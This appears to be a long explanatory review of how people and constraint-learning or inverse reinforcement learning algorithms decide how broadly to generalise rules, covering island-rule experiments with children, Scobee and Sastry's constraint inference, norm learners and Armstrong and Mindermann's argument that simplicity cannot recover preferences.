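The adults were also readier to apply the rule to a visitor, a spiky purple "Zorg" (42% on the 20% island), than to the island's other group (28%). This is odd if people simply decide how far to extend a rule beyond the known offenders. A likely explanation is that participants saw 28 Hibbles wearing ribbons without any comment from the narrator and may have taken this as permission, whereas they had not seen how the islanders treat Zorgs.

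### Why some prior is unavoidable

The unbiased learner in the table already has a much easier task because it considers only two readings, "this group" and "everyone". On the 20% island, if it also considered "only the four individuals in the video", that reading would be favoured over "all ribboned Glerks" by (7/4)⁴, or about 9 to 1, and over "everyone" by about 5,900 to 1. The learner would conclude that the fifth Glerk may wear a ribbon.

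Someone who hears four Dalmatians called "feps" will probably decide that the word means Dalmatians, not dogs in general (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007). Xu and Tenenbaum's model of word learning rules out the conclusion that the word means only those four animals by giving a prior probability of zero to almost every possible set of objects. Only the categories in a tree of kinds, such as Dalmatians, dogs and animals, have a prior above zero, and the examples determine which of these is most probable.

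People seem to do something similar with rules. Of the 198 interpretable rules that children stated in Partington and colleagues' experiment, only ten were of the type "only certain Glerks cannot wear hats". So the prior excludes nearly all the gerrymandered readings before any evidence arrives, and divides the remaining probability between the broad readings and the narrow ones. The exclusion is indispensable, but the division could favour either broad or narrow readings.

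Psychologists disagree about whether people follow the size principle. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* describes an experiment by Endress, who played people spoken syllables in an ABB pattern, where the second and third syllables match. Listeners then chose between monkey calls in the same pattern and human syllables in an AAB pattern. They preferred the human syllables, which fit only the much broader rule "any human speech". Endress took this as evidence against the size principle. Frank replied that people may just prefer speech to monkey calls, and according to the review, the question is unsettled.

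### Children, and where the lean might come from

Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children aged 5 to 8, using only the 20% and 80% islands. On the 20% island, the five- and six-year-olds extended the rule to the other group in 66% of judgments, against 38% for the seven- and eight-year-olds. Group size barely affected the younger children's judgments. They applied the rule to everyone, including the visitor, in 62% of trials on the 20% island and 58% on the 80% island. For the older children, the figure rose from 24% to 55%. These percentages exclude the 22% of trials in which the child didn't apply the rule even to the group in the video. When asked to put the rule into words, even the younger children took some account of group size. The children's data are noisier than the adults'.

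The researchers leave open two explanations for why people lean towards the wide reading. People may hold an overhypothesis, a belief about rules in general that they form from the rules they already know. Here, the belief would be that norms bind everybody unless there is evidence to the contrary. Or people may give extra weight to the wide reading after finding that it fits the evidence, just as they often favour simple explanations.

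These explanations have different implications for a machine learner. An overhypothesis could change with experience, so people who grew up among different rules might lean the other way. The boost could also be a preference for simplicity. The experiment can't exclude that, because its wide rule, "No hats allowed", was also shorter than "Glerks cannot wear hats". Separating breadth from brevity would require an island where the wider rule takes longer to state.

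### Acts, outcomes and unlisted actions

There is direct evidence that people form overhypotheses, although it concerns what a rule forbids, not whom it binds. A rule about litter might forbid only dropping it, or it might also forbid leaving someone else's litter on the ground. Psychologists call the first reading act-based and the second consequence-based. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues use the size principle to explain why people draw such distinctions in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. The outcomes people cause are a subset of those they cause or allow, so if every violation a learner hears about is something a person did, the size principle favours the narrower, act-based reading.

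*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about this work, reports that participants who saw examples of someone's action causing a bad outcome applied the rule to other actions and other outcomes. They applied it to people who merely failed to prevent a bad outcome only if the examples included such failures.

One example was enough for people to infer an act-based rule. The size principle alone can't easily explain this, because if counting failures to act would double the number of possible violations, one example favours the narrower reading by only 2 to 1. People therefore probably expect act-based rules before they see any evidence. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) asked whether that expectation is innate or learned. They taught some participants three act-based rules and others three consequence-based ones, then gave everyone a new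 rule to work out. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. Learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In a final study, reading about laws that punish accidents made people more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

Participants in these experiments tended to assume that a rule applies to a wide group of people but forbids a narrow range of actions, so people don't have a general preference for broad rules. A preference for short rules might produce both results, since "don't drop litter" is shorter than "don't drop litter or leave it lying there". But that is a guess, and brevity alone wouldn't explain why a few consequence-based examples shift people's expectations.

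It is also doubtful that most real norms are act-based. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, points out that many wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A learner who generalised from "don't hit" and "don't steal" would miss these.

*Rational rules*, the Nichols book that May reviews, takes the same approach to conduct that no rule mentions. In the farm experiment, adults who read two rules about what mice must not do assumed that everything else was allowed. Stegall and colleagues also gave people two duties ("Mice must visit the Red Barn") and asked about a barn that neither duty mentioned. Adults tended to think that a mouse was free to go there, but 23 of 33 children aged 4 to 6 said that it was not okay. As with the ribbons, the youngest participants inferred the most prohibition, though here they had only a list of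 duties to go on and no violations.

### One norm and many desires

On the island, the narrator announced that there was a rule, but someone in an unfamiliar cafeteria has to work out whether there is one. Tan and Ong modelled how people do this with a small causal network. A norm, if it exists, influences both the diner who might return a tray and the onlooker who might complain, as do their own desires. Because the two share one norm, the onlooker's complaint is evidence about what the diner was supposed to do. The model assumes from the start that its only norm binds everyone present, so it doesn't infer the norm's wide scope from the evidence.

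Tan and Ong then removed each part in turn. Without desires, the model predicted people's judgments poorly in both scenarios. Such a model has trouble accounting for a person who knows the norm and breaks it anyway. Removing norms clearly worsened predictions only in the littering scenario, where the correlation fell from 0.93 for the full model to 0.77. In the tray scenario, desires alone did exactly as well as the full model. So the evidence for a separate shared norm comes mostly from the littering scenario. Tan and Ong suggest that a norm's restraining effect is easier to see with prohibitions, like the one on littering, because they tend to conflict with what people want.

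They also tried a version in which norms affect behaviour only through desires, so that people obey a rule only if it makes them want to. After someone littered, it overestimated the chance that a norm against littering existed, because it attributed the littering to a desire to litter.

Many of their participants were already sure that the norms existed, which made it easier to detect their belief falling after a violation but harder to detect it rising after someone complied. Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, avoided the second problem by using groups of cartoon characters that might or might not have a norm of moving in straight lines. Before watching, people put the chance of a norm at about 50%, and their estimates rose with the number of characters who moved that way. The estimate was below 50% when a quarter of the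 characters did so, no different from 50% when half did, and well above 50% when three-quarters did. People can thus infer a norm despite a few violations, which Scobee and Sastry's method cannot do. But the participants inferred the norm from regularity alone, as nobody objected to the deviants. A robot that did the same with office workers who like the shade would mistake their habit for a rule.

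Assuming one norm for everybody still allows norms for particular roles. Oldenburg and Tan make the same assumption in their simulated community, where it saves each agent from working out what every other agent believes the norms are. One of their norms requires anyone who looks like a cleaner to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted. Formally this norm applies to everyone, but only cleaners ever have to act on it. The rule is longer because its conditions have to specify the role.

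### Is people's prior correct?

These experiments don't show that people are right to generalise the way they do. Partington and colleagues observe that most rules of behaviour, across history and cultures, apply only to some people. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till. If so, a learner who expects rules to apply to everyone will often infer rules that are too broad. The researchers also caution that their results may not carry over to other cultures or to rules with more moral weight than a ban on ribbons.

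A norm consists of what people expect of one another, so a misreading that enough people share can become the norm. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) produced something like this in an experiment, reported in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*. Participants read that purple berries were unsafe for Hibbles, then wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child about the island. The next participants learned about the island only from those messages and wrote their own, and this continued for four generations. In the first generation, 9% of messages simply told Glerks not to eat the berries. By the fourth, 44% did. Agreement that Glerks had a rule against eating them began at 1.43 on a scale of 1 to 6 and rose by about 0.7 per generation.

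The short message "Don't eat the purple berries" applies to everyone because it leaves out who is in danger and why. A preference for short rules can therefore make norms broader without any new evidence about the berries. A newcomer in the fourth generation who expected a broad rule would be closer to the actual norm than one who carefully reconstructed the original danger.

People can also narrow a rule by asking what it is for. *Learning social rules* argues that understanding a rule means finding its purpose, which indicates where the rule should and shouldn't apply. Someone who knows that the gardener has just reseeded the lawn can work out that the rule covers other new grass but not the park, without seeing another violation. *What do moral rules mean?* uses almost the same example. It proposes that "No walking on the grass" summarises an agreement that rational people would reach,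 so people understand much more from the sign than its words. The size principle doesn't take purposes into account, and the ban on ribbons on the island had no apparent point. Purposes can also show that a norm is bad. May objects that what parents or society label a violation isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics, so a learner could infer the existing norms perfectly and still have learned something unjust.

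A system that has to predict how people will read a rule benefits from knowing people's prior, even if that prior is mistaken. Suppose the caretaker posts four complaints about people crossing the lawn, all of them couriers, and couriers are a fifth of those who use the door. A robot with equal priors would expect nearly all the office staff to conclude that the rule doesn't apply to them. But if the staff are like the adults on the island, more than a quarter will think it does.

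## How do constraint-learning algorithms decide how much to forbid?

Unlike people, who bring a prior to every new rule they meet, a constraint-learning algorithm has only the prior its designers give it. That prior is often a single number, such as a size penalty or a stopping threshold. Without such a limit, the method that much of the field builds on forbids everything that doesn't appear in the recordings.

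### Maximum likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry start from a model of the world that omits the unknown constraints. In one of their examples, the model describes a generic car that can reach 500 km/h. The observed car never exceeds 100 km/h, because the road has a speed limit, and never accelerates by more than 4 m/s², because its engine can't. The method looks for constraints that would explain the difference between the model and the observed driving, and it treats legal and mechanical limits the same way.

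The designer also supplies the reward, which the method takes as known. For N independent demonstrations that all obey a constraint C,

P(demonstrations | C) = e^(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / Z(C)^N

where R₁ to R_N are the rewards of the demonstrated paths, and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over every path that C still allows. The top line is the same for every constraint, so the best constraint is the one with the smallest Z(C).

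An unrestricted search always ends up forbidding every state-action pair that doesn't appear in the demonstrations, because forbidding such a pair never contradicts a demonstration and never increases Z(C).

Scobee and Sastry discuss three remedies. A designer can restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints, such as a family of unsafe regions calculated in advance from the physics of the system. Or the designer can charge for size, counting how many single states, actions and features a constraint forbids. The trouble with charging for size is the number of combinations to compare. On a 9-by-9 grid, the 81 squares alone give about 2.4 × 10²⁴. So they use the remaining option, which adds constraints one at a time:

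1. Work out how probable each path is under the current model.
2. For each single state, action or feature, add up the probability of all the paths that would touch it.
3. Discard the candidates that any demonstration touches, and forbid the one with the largest total.
4. Update the model and repeat, until the next constraint would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold.

This search can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that after two rounds it has removed at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and that the guarantee never drops below 63%, however many rounds follow.

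### What the threshold does

The threshold applies to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the distribution of paths people took is from the distribution the model predicts. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to likelihood because the likelihood of a set of demonstrations depends on how many there are. If a new constraint removes a share p of the remaining probability, the divergence falls by −ln(1 − p), whatever the number of demonstrations. With their threshold of 0.1, the algorithm therefore adds a constraint only if it would rule out paths that make up at least 9.5% of the probability under the current model.

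At the office door, this method works differently from the description-length calculation. Suppose the candidates for banning are the ten single routes plus the feature "grass". Banning grass removes 40% of the probability, more than banning any single route does, so the algorithm adds that ban first. Six routes remain, three of them paved routes that nobody has used. Banning these one at a time removes 17%, 20% and then 25% of the remaining probability. All three exceed the 9.5% cutoff, so the robot concludes "use only these three routes" as soon as it has seen one walk along each. After seeing only one walk, it forbids the other nine routes. With a threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to 18%, the search stops at "keep off this lawn" because banning another route would remove only 17%.

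With a threshold on the gain per walk, the robot also never adopts the list of banned routes, however many walks it sees. With the parsimony prior, it adopted the list at the 21st walk. Never adopting it is an advantage if people use the three routes out of habit, but if security staff have closed the other seven, the robot will never find out from watching.

The list of candidates matters as much as the threshold. If the list doesn't include "grass", a robot with a threshold of 0.2 infers no rule, because no single route accounts for more than 10%.

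### A grid and sixteen people

In Scobee and Sastry's first test, simulated agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. They could move one square in any of eight directions and preferred short paths. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the constraints the program inferred matched real ones.

Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations. Lowering the threshold produced more false constraints, while adding demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model's predictions fitted the recorded paths very closely, but many of its constraints were false. They chose a threshold of 0.1 as a compromise between close fit and few false constraints.

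They used the same threshold in a second test, in which 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The program correctly located the obstacle in the middle, but it also forbade three free squares and missed some of the squares the obstacle covered. A lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle but risked forbidding more free squares.

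The program didn't forbid the missing squares because hardly any predicted path reached them once it had forbidden the squares around them, so forbidding them too would have gained almost nothing. For the same reason, it never learned that the grid's rules banned moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so no sensible agent would have made that move anyway, and its absence from the recordings was unsurprising.

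More data helps only slowly with prohibitions like these. Suppose one walker in a hundred would cut through a flowerbed if nobody minded. Each observed walk that avoids the flowerbed then adds 0.0145 bits of evidence for a ban. Under a parsimony prior that penalizes the rule by 3 bits, the robot needs 207 such walks before the ban becomes more probable than no rule. If the algorithm instead requires a gain of 0.1 per walk, the robot never infers the ban. Missing the ban does no harm while the robot is only walking to the door, but it matters if someone sends the robot to fetch a ball from the flowerbed.

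### Penalising size in a neural network

A robot's position, joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so there are too many candidate constraints to check one by one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between teaching a simulated agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current scores and lowering the scores of conduct that the agent shows but the expert doesn't.

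A network this flexible can memorise the expert's path, so the researchers subtract a penalty equal to δ times the amount by which the scores fall short of 1. The larger δ is, the more a prohibition has to help explain the expert's behaviour to outweigh its penalty. They set δ to 0.5 in two environments and 0.6 in a third.

The penalty is summed only over the expert's paths and the simulated agent's. Forbidding a place that neither of them visits does not increase the penalty or improve the rest of the objective, so whether the network forbids it depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

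The experiments give good reason to worry about this. An adaptation of a well-known imitation-learning algorithm was one of the rival methods whose constraints held back other robots, yet it had done as well as the new method in the environments where it learned them. Those tests couldn't have shown that its constraints were too broad, since an overbroad rule doesn't hurt performance on a task where the expert's path stays open. It isn't clear how much δ contributes to the new method's success, though. The paper's ablation tests, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, remove two other components but keep the penalty.

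### Risk limits and region sizes

Someone walking beside the lawn on an icy morning might accidentally slip onto it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to such cases by giving each forbidden state a risk limit, ψ. An agent may take an action only if the chance of landing in that state as a result is at most ψ. Setting ψ to 0 allows no risk, and setting it to 1 effectively removes the constraint.

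A stricter limit is provably at least as likely as a looser one, provided it doesn't rule out a demonstration. The learner therefore sets the limit, ψ, to the highest risk it has seen an expert take, with a floor that ensures everyone has at least one legal move. This is the old tendency to forbid everything unobserved, applied to risk. If every recorded walker kept a metre from the grass, the learner would conclude that nobody may go closer.

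In their test, again on a grid with 100 demonstrations, each move had a 10% chance of going in the wrong direction. The first three constraints raised the likelihood enormously, and the gains fell off after the fourth. Stopping there would have missed the fifth constraint, which was also real. The sixth was false and lay just outside the area that the demonstrations covered. They also fixed ψ at 0.25 for both real and candidate constraints, so the test doesn't show how well the learner chooses ψ.

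Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, point out another way in which a constraint's breadth is fixed before any data are collected. To apply the method to a swinging pendulum, they divided its possible angles and speeds into 100 cells, each a candidate constraint. They advise making candidates equal in size because a larger region can "explain away" more of the demonstrator's detours, which gives it an unfair advantage. With equal cells, each constraint forbids an area the size of one cell. Both true constraints in their main experiments filled exactly one cell, which is about as favourable as a test can be, since a boundary in practice would usually cut across several.

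### Keeping several possibilities open

All these methods commit to one answer, even when another is nearly as good. Stocking and colleagues add a Bayesian update that estimates how confident to be in the inferred constraint. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the learner keeps a probability distribution over possible constraints, draws complete guesses from it, and then requests a demonstration between a start and a goal that should reduce the remaining uncertainty.

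At the office, this might mean asking someone to walk to the door from the bicycle shed, if one of the unused paved routes is by far the shortest way. If she takes it, that rules out "use only these three routes", while if she goes a longer way, the rule becomes much more plausible. Either way, the answer depends less on a number that a designer picked.

Oldenburg and Tan's norm learner is also Bayesian, but it can't track every possible rule set, so it updates each of its 68 norms separately, as though that norm were the only one. Every norm starts with a probability of 0.05, regardless of its length, and the learner adopts it when that probability reaches 0.95. The evidence must therefore favour a norm by 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, or 8.5 bits.

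Updating each rule separately makes it easy to adopt too many norms. With the office door's likelihoods, the robot would adopt "use only these three routes" at the 5th walk, then both "keep off this lawn" and "keep off all grass" at the 12th. The three-route rule already explains why nobody crosses the lawn, so a learner that evaluated the rules jointly would gain nothing from adding the other two. Oldenburg and Tan attribute their learner's overlapping norms to the lack of joint evaluation.

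As their learner observed more, it adopted more of the real norms, but a larger share of the norms it adopted were false. With five norms in force, it had adopted only 25% of the real norms after 75 steps, and 47% of the norms it had adopted were real. By step 300, it had adopted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, by contrast, extra demonstrations reduced the false constraints. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), in which one robot infers another's limitations from working with it, also reports that more data helped. In a setting with two mobile robot arms, the error fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. The results probably differ because someone eventually breaks most false constraints, but nobody had occasion to break the accidental rule about the polluted river, so the evidence for it kept accumulating.

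The learner also missed a real norm that was hard to obey. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, which meant chasing the cleaner around the map, and they often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4. When Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together without any experienced agents to copy, the learners still converged on shared norms. Many of these were pointless, and one of the most common was a ban on moving while facing east.

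### Extracting explicit norms

Scheutz and Little's supermarket learner treats the first action it sees in any position as obligatory. If a second shopper does something else there, both actions become permitted, and every unseen action stays forbidden. The learner has no numerical setting for breadth, and only new demonstrations can loosen its rules.

In the same supermarket, this extreme caution works well. The learner could fetch a basket nearly every time from the start of its training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning took about 1,500 attempts to do as well. On the full shopping task, an ordinary learner could begin with more than 50 norm violations per attempt. But Scheutz and Little acknowledge that rules tied to particular positions don't carry over easily to a shop with a different layout. Even in the same shop, if somebody bumped the robot into an unfamiliar position, the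 rules would forbid every action.

Their second algorithm produces more general rules. It compares recordings, finds the positions they share, and notes which facts changed between one shared position and the next. It inferred from only two shopping trips that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay, and go to the exit. These rules make sense in any supermarket, though a customer who looks around and leaves empty-handed would break three of them.

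Kasenberg and colleagues look for norms that have short formulas and that the recorded conduct violates much less than random conduct would. A norm that random conduct rarely violates therefore scores low on the second objective. Their program searches for norms that do well on both, but this leaves open how much a norm's fit must improve to justify an extra symbol in its formula.

### Forbidding only what would have paid better

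Constraint-learning algorithms often forbid whatever nobody did. One improvement is to forbid only what people had a reason to do but didn't. Zhang and colleagues do this with synthetic violations, so unseen conduct doesn't count as evidence of a prohibition if it would have earned less than the expert's. But another term in their training objective penalises the network for placing the expert's conduct deep inside the permitted region, which should pull the boundary in towards the demonstrations and so forbid more.

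The researchers tested the method in four simulated mazes, measuring the overlap between the real and inferred forbidden regions as a share of their combined area. The overlap averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for an earlier method, ICSDICE, which also needs recordings of agents that may be breaking the rules. However, these scores reflect the shape of the inferred region more than its breadth, because the researchers counted the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden for every method. If an obstacle filled 10% of a maze, even a map that covered it completely could score only 0.67. In tests on five simulated robots, the network had to set its own boundary, and there were 35% to 97% fewer violations than with ICSDICE.

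Another of their experiments tests breadth almost in isolation. The learner was told that the robot mustn't go back beyond some line and had to find only the line's position, which was actually −3. From a single demonstration, a version of the method designed for constraints of known form put the line at −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, so it wrongly barred the second robot from nearly a full unit of permitted ground. ICSDICE put the lines at −1.23 and −3.99, much too strict for the first robot and too lenient for the second. A rule defined by a single number can't have contrived boundaries, but it can evidently still forbid too much.

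### Who chooses the setting?

| Method | What sets the breadth | How the designers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | Minimum gain per constraint (0.1) | By comparing values on a grid with known constraints |
| *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | Size penalty δ (0.5 or 0.6) | Separately for each environment |
| McPherson and colleagues | Risk limit ψ, and when to stop adding constraints | ψ as low as the demonstrations allow, but fixed at 0.25 in the test |
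| Stocking and colleagues | Size of the candidate regions | By dividing the range of states into equal cells |
| Oldenburg and Tan | Starting probability (0.05) and adoption threshold (0.95) | In advance, the same for every norm |
| Scheutz and Little | Default for unseen actions | Always forbidden |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights in the training objective, and a 15% cut-off in the mazes | Weights by environment, cut-off the same for all methods |

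Scobee and Sastry could tell that 0.1 was a sensible compromise because they had built the grid and knew which constraints were false. A robot in a real office doesn't have that knowledge. Its owner could hold back some recordings and check whether anyone in them uses a forbidden route, which would expose some overbroad rules. But if everyone at this door keeps to the same three routes, the held-back recordings will fit the rule "use only these three routes" as well as the others did. A more demanding test is whether the constraint still works when the task or the robot changes.

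### Do learned constraints carry over?

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned constraint can be too broad even when the demonstrations are ideal. Suppose experts drive through a forest without hitting any trees. The real constraint covers the places where the trees stand. But a car two metres from a tree at high speed will crash whatever the driver does, so safe recordings never include that situation either. A driver who obeys "don't hit trees" also obeys "don't get into a position where you can't avoid a tree", so the two rules produce exactly the same recordings.

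Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint learning recovers the second and wider rule. This rule forbids every state from which failure is inevitable, a region control engineers call a backward reachable tube. The extra restrictions don't hinder the original car, since a safe driver would avoid those states anyway. But the region depends on the vehicle's brakes and steering, so a constraint learned from lorries would keep a bicycle needlessly far from the trees, and one learned from bicycles would let a lorry get too close.

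*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* transferred constraints to a robot of a different shape by retraining the network on the robot's position alone. The learned rule therefore couldn't depend on how fast the robot moved or how many legs it had. The designers had done part of the generalising themselves by deciding which features the rule could use.

Learning from many tasks also helps an algorithm determine how much to forbid, without requiring its designer to decide. An expert doing varied tasks visits more places, and the learner can't forbid any of them. Varied tasks also give the expert reasons to take more of the forbidden actions, so avoiding them becomes evidence that they are forbidden. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this approach, looking for a single constraint that separates the expert's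 conduct from the learner's across all the tasks.

Multi-task learning doesn't fully solve the problem. *ILCL* (2025) compared several methods on constraints about the order and timing of events, and in two of its four environments the multi-task method forbade too little and earned high rewards by breaking the rules. The paper's own method, also called ILCL, writes constraints as logical formulas and had the lowest violation rates in all four. It also learned in simulation to keep a peg in stable contact while fitting it into a shallow hole, and a real robot then followed the same constraint in new setups.

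## Can a preference for simplicity reveal what the observed people want?

An algorithm can't identify what people are passing up without information about what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer their wants from behaviour, but any behaviour is consistent with many rewards. The most awkward is a reward of zero for everything. If the people walking to the office door don't care what happens, no route is better than any other, so whatever they do is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) also point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who wants nothing may happen to act exactly like someone who wants something.

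### Early ways to choose a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, looked for rewards that make the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and charged each reward for its size. Take one walker who chooses the path over the lawn. In a one-step version of the method, the learner gives each option a reward between −1 and 1 so as to maximise

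R(path) − R(lawn) − λ(|R(path)| + |R(lawn)|)

Each unit of reward for the path, or of negative reward for the lawn, widens the margin by 1 and adds a simplicity penalty of λ. If λ is below 1, the learner assigns a reward of 1 to the path and −1 to the lawn. If λ is above 1, it sets both to zero. Too strong a preference for simple rewards therefore produces the all-zero answer that Ng and Russell wanted to exclude. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) analyses how to choose λ so that as many rewards as possible, but not all, are zero.

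Other methods keep a probability distribution over rewards, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A prior that favours simple rewards can then replace the penalty, and the learner can ask for more information where it is still uncertain.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assumed that people take a path with probability proportional to e^R, the same formula that Scobee and Sastry later used to find constraints. Under this assumption, if the reward were zero, people would be equally likely to pick any route. With four of the ten routes crossing the lawn, the chance that 21 random walks would all avoid it is 0.6²¹, or about 1 in 46,000. The learner can therefore reject zero reward on the evidence, without any preference for simplicity.

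The method also predicts well. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and trained the model on a fifth of the trips. On the rest, its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, against 72% for a model that just picks the fastest route. This accuracy is weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted, because if a driver keeps to a familiar road out of habit, the model treats the habit as a liking for that kind of road.

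### Wants depend on how people choose

An example from the same paper shows that a learner can infer a false preference if it is wrong about how people choose. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. Drivers who compare whole routes will take each route a third of the time. Drivers who choose one junction at a time will take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If a learner wrongly assumes that the second group compares whole routes, it will infer that the separate route is worth 0.69 more to them than either of the others (the natural logarithm of 2).

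A good fit doesn't rule out this mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the maximum entropy model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. The model recovers a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the one the person has.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the learner has to infer how a person chooses as well as what they want. They call the person's way of choosing the planner, p. It takes a reward R and produces a policy, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. The learner sees only the policy and has to split it into p and R.

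Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation can't help. Any reward then fits, because a planner can always ignore the reward and still produce the observed policy. The usual solution to such problems is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations that fit are also very simple.

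### Three degenerate readings of one choice

For a walker who always takes the path, the three explanations look like this:

| Planner | Reward for the path | Reward for the lawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes the path whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Path |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Path |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Path |

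All three produce the same behaviour, but they imply very different ways for a robot to help. With the indifferent planner, the walker doesn't care what the robot does. With the anti-greedy planner, she has been choosing what she likes least, so the robot should carry her across the lawn.

The greedy reading looks sensible here only because the walker made no mistake. Suppose that every evening she takes the long way to her bus stop, misses the bus and swears. The greedy reading gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she did at each step, including taking the long way and swearing. Under that reading she never makes a mistake, so a robot designed to help her would make sure she missed the bus again. Under the anti-greedy reading, she makes a mistake at every step.

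### Why the absurd readings are short

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for the walker's whole policy takes 1,000,000 bits. If a planner and a reward fit the policy, applying the planner to the reward produces that policy, which takes perhaps 20 more bits of code. The pair must therefore take at least 999,980 bits, because a shorter pair would give a shorter program for the policy.

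The degenerate pairs are hardly longer than that. To build the indifferent pair, a programmer adds "ignore the reward and do this" to the policy's program and sets the reward to zero. The greedy pair uses the same program in its reward rule, "give 1 for whatever this program would do, and 0 otherwise". If the additions take 50 bits, each pair is 1,000,050 bits long, so no explanation can be more than 70 bits shorter than either pair.

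A similar construction reverses any sensible explanation. One sensible explanation is that the walker dislikes the lawn and tries to get what she likes. Negating both the planner p and the reward R gives a walker who loves the lawn and reliably does the opposite of what would please her. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and its description is only a few bits longer or shorter.

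### How strong is the argument?

The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-digit name. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or negating a reward, have short programs in it. This restriction seems fair, since a designer who could give the sensible pair a short name would already know what people want.

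It is harder to show that a learner would choose a pair than to show that the pair is nearly the shortest. Seventy bits is tiny next to a million, but under a simplicity prior each extra bit halves the probability. If the sensible pair were 70 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, it would be about 10²¹ times more probable. So it matters a great deal whether the sensible pair is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture.

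Their main reason is that a sensible pair has to contain information about which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair has to get such details right. They add that people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for it in several thousand years of trying. If the extra information took 1,000 bits beyond the policy, a preference for simplicity would strongly favor the degenerate pairs.

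But this shows only that the sensible pair is long, and the policy is long too. If the walker's conduct really comes from wants and biased planning, the shortest program for her conduct may already contain both. Each degenerate pair would then have to include both and add something of its own, so the sensible pair would be the shortest. Similarly, someone could replace the laws of physics with a complete list of everything that happens, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. However, it seems doubtful that a brain keeps its wants separate from its planning. If it doesn't, it may not be possible to tell from the shortest program for someone's behaviour which part is the wants. The conjecture is plausible, but it has much weaker support than the claim that the degenerate pairs are short.

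The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, the sensible reading is about 1,000 times more probable than its reverse. However, the two pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no observation can change those odds, and a language that wrote the reversed pair more briefly would favour it instead. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, contrasts this with physics, where two theories with identical predictions are equally useful. The choice matters for a robot, because one that acts on R will do the opposite of one that acts on −R. At even odds the two rewards cancel out, and the robot has no reason to choose one action over another.

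Occam's razor also fails under other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length barely changes the indifferent pair's score. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy pair, which has one of the simplest planners. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a mixed pair that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others could still pass.

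Armstrong and Mindermann also borrow a bound on how badly a robot might do. Regret is the reward someone loses compared with the best possible choice. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a robot choosing between path and lawn could have a regret of 2 by picking the option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Flipping a coin brings the worst case down to 1, and no strategy does better. In general, a robot with no information about the reward can't guarantee less than half the maximum regret. However, the reward that produces this worst case may be very unlikely.

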